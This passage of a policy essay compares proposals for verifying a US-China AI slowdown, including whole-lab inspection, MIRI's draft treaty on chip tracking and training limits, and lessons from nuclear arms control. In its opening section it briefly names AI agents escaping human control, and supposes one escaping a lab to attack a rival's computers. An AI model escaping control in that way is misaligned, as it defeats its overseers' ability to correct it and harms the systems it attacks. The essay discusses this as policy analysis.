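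### Shared dangers and a possible shock

Choussat and Khoja would accept these costs mainly because many dangers from AI would hurt both countries, whichever one built the AI. They mention mass unemployment, terrorists with powerful weapons, and AI agents that escape human control. They also fear that a race for military advantage could lead to sabotage and then to war.

Some of these dangers give a government more reason than others to inspect its rival. An AI agent that escapes from a Chinese laboratory could attack American computers, so the United States has an interest in how that laboratory operates. A government worried about unemployment could restrict the use of AI at home without inspecting any foreign company. A government that expects to win the military race may see its rival's fear as an advantage.

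Choussat and Khoja concede that the political will for a slowdown does not yet exist, but think a shock could create it quickly. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, also thinks events will change the politics, with rapid progress or repeated incidents soon leading governments to try to control the speed of AI development. He warns that policymakers will choose a flawed method if nobody has prepared a better one. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) includes a scenario in which a joint slowdown begins after a "warning shot".

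The incidents of 2026 have led to much weaker measures than this proposal. American and Chinese officials agreed to warn each other about AI accidents. In December the White House said American AI companies would hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Such auditors could test how much an outsider can learn from a company's records, and Choussat and Khoja suggest that whole-lab inspection could start domestically. But a company has far less to fear from an auditor it hires than from an inspector who reports to a rival government.

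A larger shock might do more, but its effect would depend on whom people blamed. If an American AI system caused a disaster by accident, the American and Chinese governments might both want limits. If Chinese hackers used AI to cause one, Americans would be more likely to demand that Chinese citizens leave the laboratories.

The effect might also be brief. Khrushchev's offer of test-ban inspections after the Cuban missile crisis lasted only about seven months. Choussat and Khoja hope inspections could support a slowdown for many years, so the inspections would have to continue after the alarm that led to them had faded.

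### Counting warheads and reading work logs

Choussat and Khoja end with a comparison to nuclear arms control. For more than two decades, they write, American and Russian inspectors walked into each other's military bases and counted warheads by hand. If that was possible, they argue, inspectors can certainly check work logs in Silicon Valley and Shenzhen.

The history shows that bitter rivals can admit each other's officers to very sensitive places. But inspectors could learn how to build a weapon from a work log, whereas they learn only how many a country has from a count. The American inspectors at Votkinsk never went inside the missile factory, and the United States gave up its demand for "anytime, anywhere" inspections. Counting warheads is more like counting chips. Inspecting a whole AI lab would be closer to letting Soviet officers read the mail at Los Alamos, where American scientists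 designed nuclear weapons, and no arms control treaty allowed that.

A better precedent is the sharing of missile test data under the 1991 START treaty. The commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* explains that each side had to share almost all the data that sensors sent back during test flights, along with the information needed to interpret it. Rivals have therefore exchanged technical data about how their weapons performed, but neither side had to hand over its engineers' notes.

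### The 2025 draft treaty

That commentary accompanies a draft treaty that Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025, nine months before the proposal for whole-lab inspection. The draft would go much further than that proposal in stopping AI development. It would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, a hundredth of the level at which a US executive order once required reports, and require approval for runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. It would also ban research that would bring superintelligence closer.

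The draft relies mainly on tracking chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. At realistic speeds, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach $10^{22}$ operations and two years to reach $10^{24}$. Each country would register its larger groups of chips, including serial numbers where available, and update the register at least every 90 days.

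Inspectors would still see a great deal of research. Before a run that needed approval, the developer would have to disclose all its training code and data under supervision. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. They could not take data or storage devices away. The two countries would also interview researchers and could place auditors in selected organisations, such as former AI laboratories. Placing auditors this way resembles whole-lab inspection on a smaller scale.

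| | Whole-lab inspection | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Main limits | Automated AI research and post-training | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence |
| Access to research | Messages, code and work logs at leading companies | Code and data for runs that need approval, interviews, and some resident auditors |
| Search for secret projects | Chip records, satellite images and electricity use | Chip registers, intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections |
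| Protection for secrets | Read-only access | No removal of data, and a duty to report only what is relevant |
| Military and intelligence sites | No special rules | Less access for foreign inspectors |

The confidentiality rules have a large gap. Inspectors on a challenge inspection may pass on only information relevant to the treaty. But the international technical body that runs the system can request copies of models during and after an approved run. Another clause requires it to give the American and Chinese governments everything it receives, unfiltered. Read literally, these clauses would let each government obtain the other's newly trained models, whereas a trusted third party would pass on only a verdict.

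The harm would be smaller than under whole-lab inspection, because the treaty would allow only modest new models that used approved techniques. It would also stop the most advanced research, leaving inspectors less new research to learn from. Still, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification might leak sensitive information and that their treaty would give up the American lead. They accept both because they think a race to superintelligence could end in human extinction.

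Another weakness is that the United States or China could veto a challenge inspection on its own territory. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, much faster than under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and could receive up to 20 such visits a year. But each inspection would first need the agreement of every member of an executive council, initially just the United States and China, and the draft makes no exception for a member whose own site is under suspicion. The convention's voting rule avoids this problem.

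If verifiers could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the draft would require the owner to switch them off. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centers, with inspectors and satellites to check. An inspector who only needs to confirm that a machine is off does not have to read any code. But the country would lose the use of those chips, including for permitted work such as answering customers' questions.

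### Classified work and the response to a refusal

An AI company might do military or intelligence work in the same building, and on the same chips, as its commercial research. Choussat and Khoja do not explain how inspectors would avoid seeing it. A version of their essay appears on the online forum LessWrong as *An international AI slowdown is ready whenever politicians are*. A commenter there raised a version of this problem, arguing that classified sites would not be open to inspectors at all and that security agencies would resist giving up an advantage in such an important technology.

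A defender of the proposal replied that verifiers could track chips to ensure that secret sites had too few to matter. How well this works depends on the limit. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, a classified site with 1,000 H100s would need more than three years for a run of $10^{26}$ operations, but less than 12 days for one of $10^{24}$. Exempting the site might therefore be acceptable under a loose cap but not under their treaty. Exempting it from a ban on certain research would be even harder, since early experiments may need few chips.

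As a compromise, the draft treaty would use more automated monitoring and allow less foreign access at sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues concede that other parties might consider this unfair. The arrangement would also leave human inspection weakest at the sites where a government could most easily hide a forbidden project.

The defender on LessWrong suggested coercing a country that refused access to a visible site, and argued that the refusal itself would justify sabotage. The essay also proposes export controls, attacks on chip suppliers and cyberattacks on training runs to slow a country that refuses or later expels inspectors.

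These threats could make refusal more likely. Inspectors who know a laboratory's networks, suppliers and staff would know how to sabotage it. A government that expected sabotage if the agreement collapsed would therefore have more reason to keep them out. Treating refusal as proof of guilt would also repeat the American mistake over Iraq, since a classified data center could be closed to inspectors because it holds military plans unrelated to training AI. Unlike Iraq, the United States and China could both retaliate with sabotage of their own.
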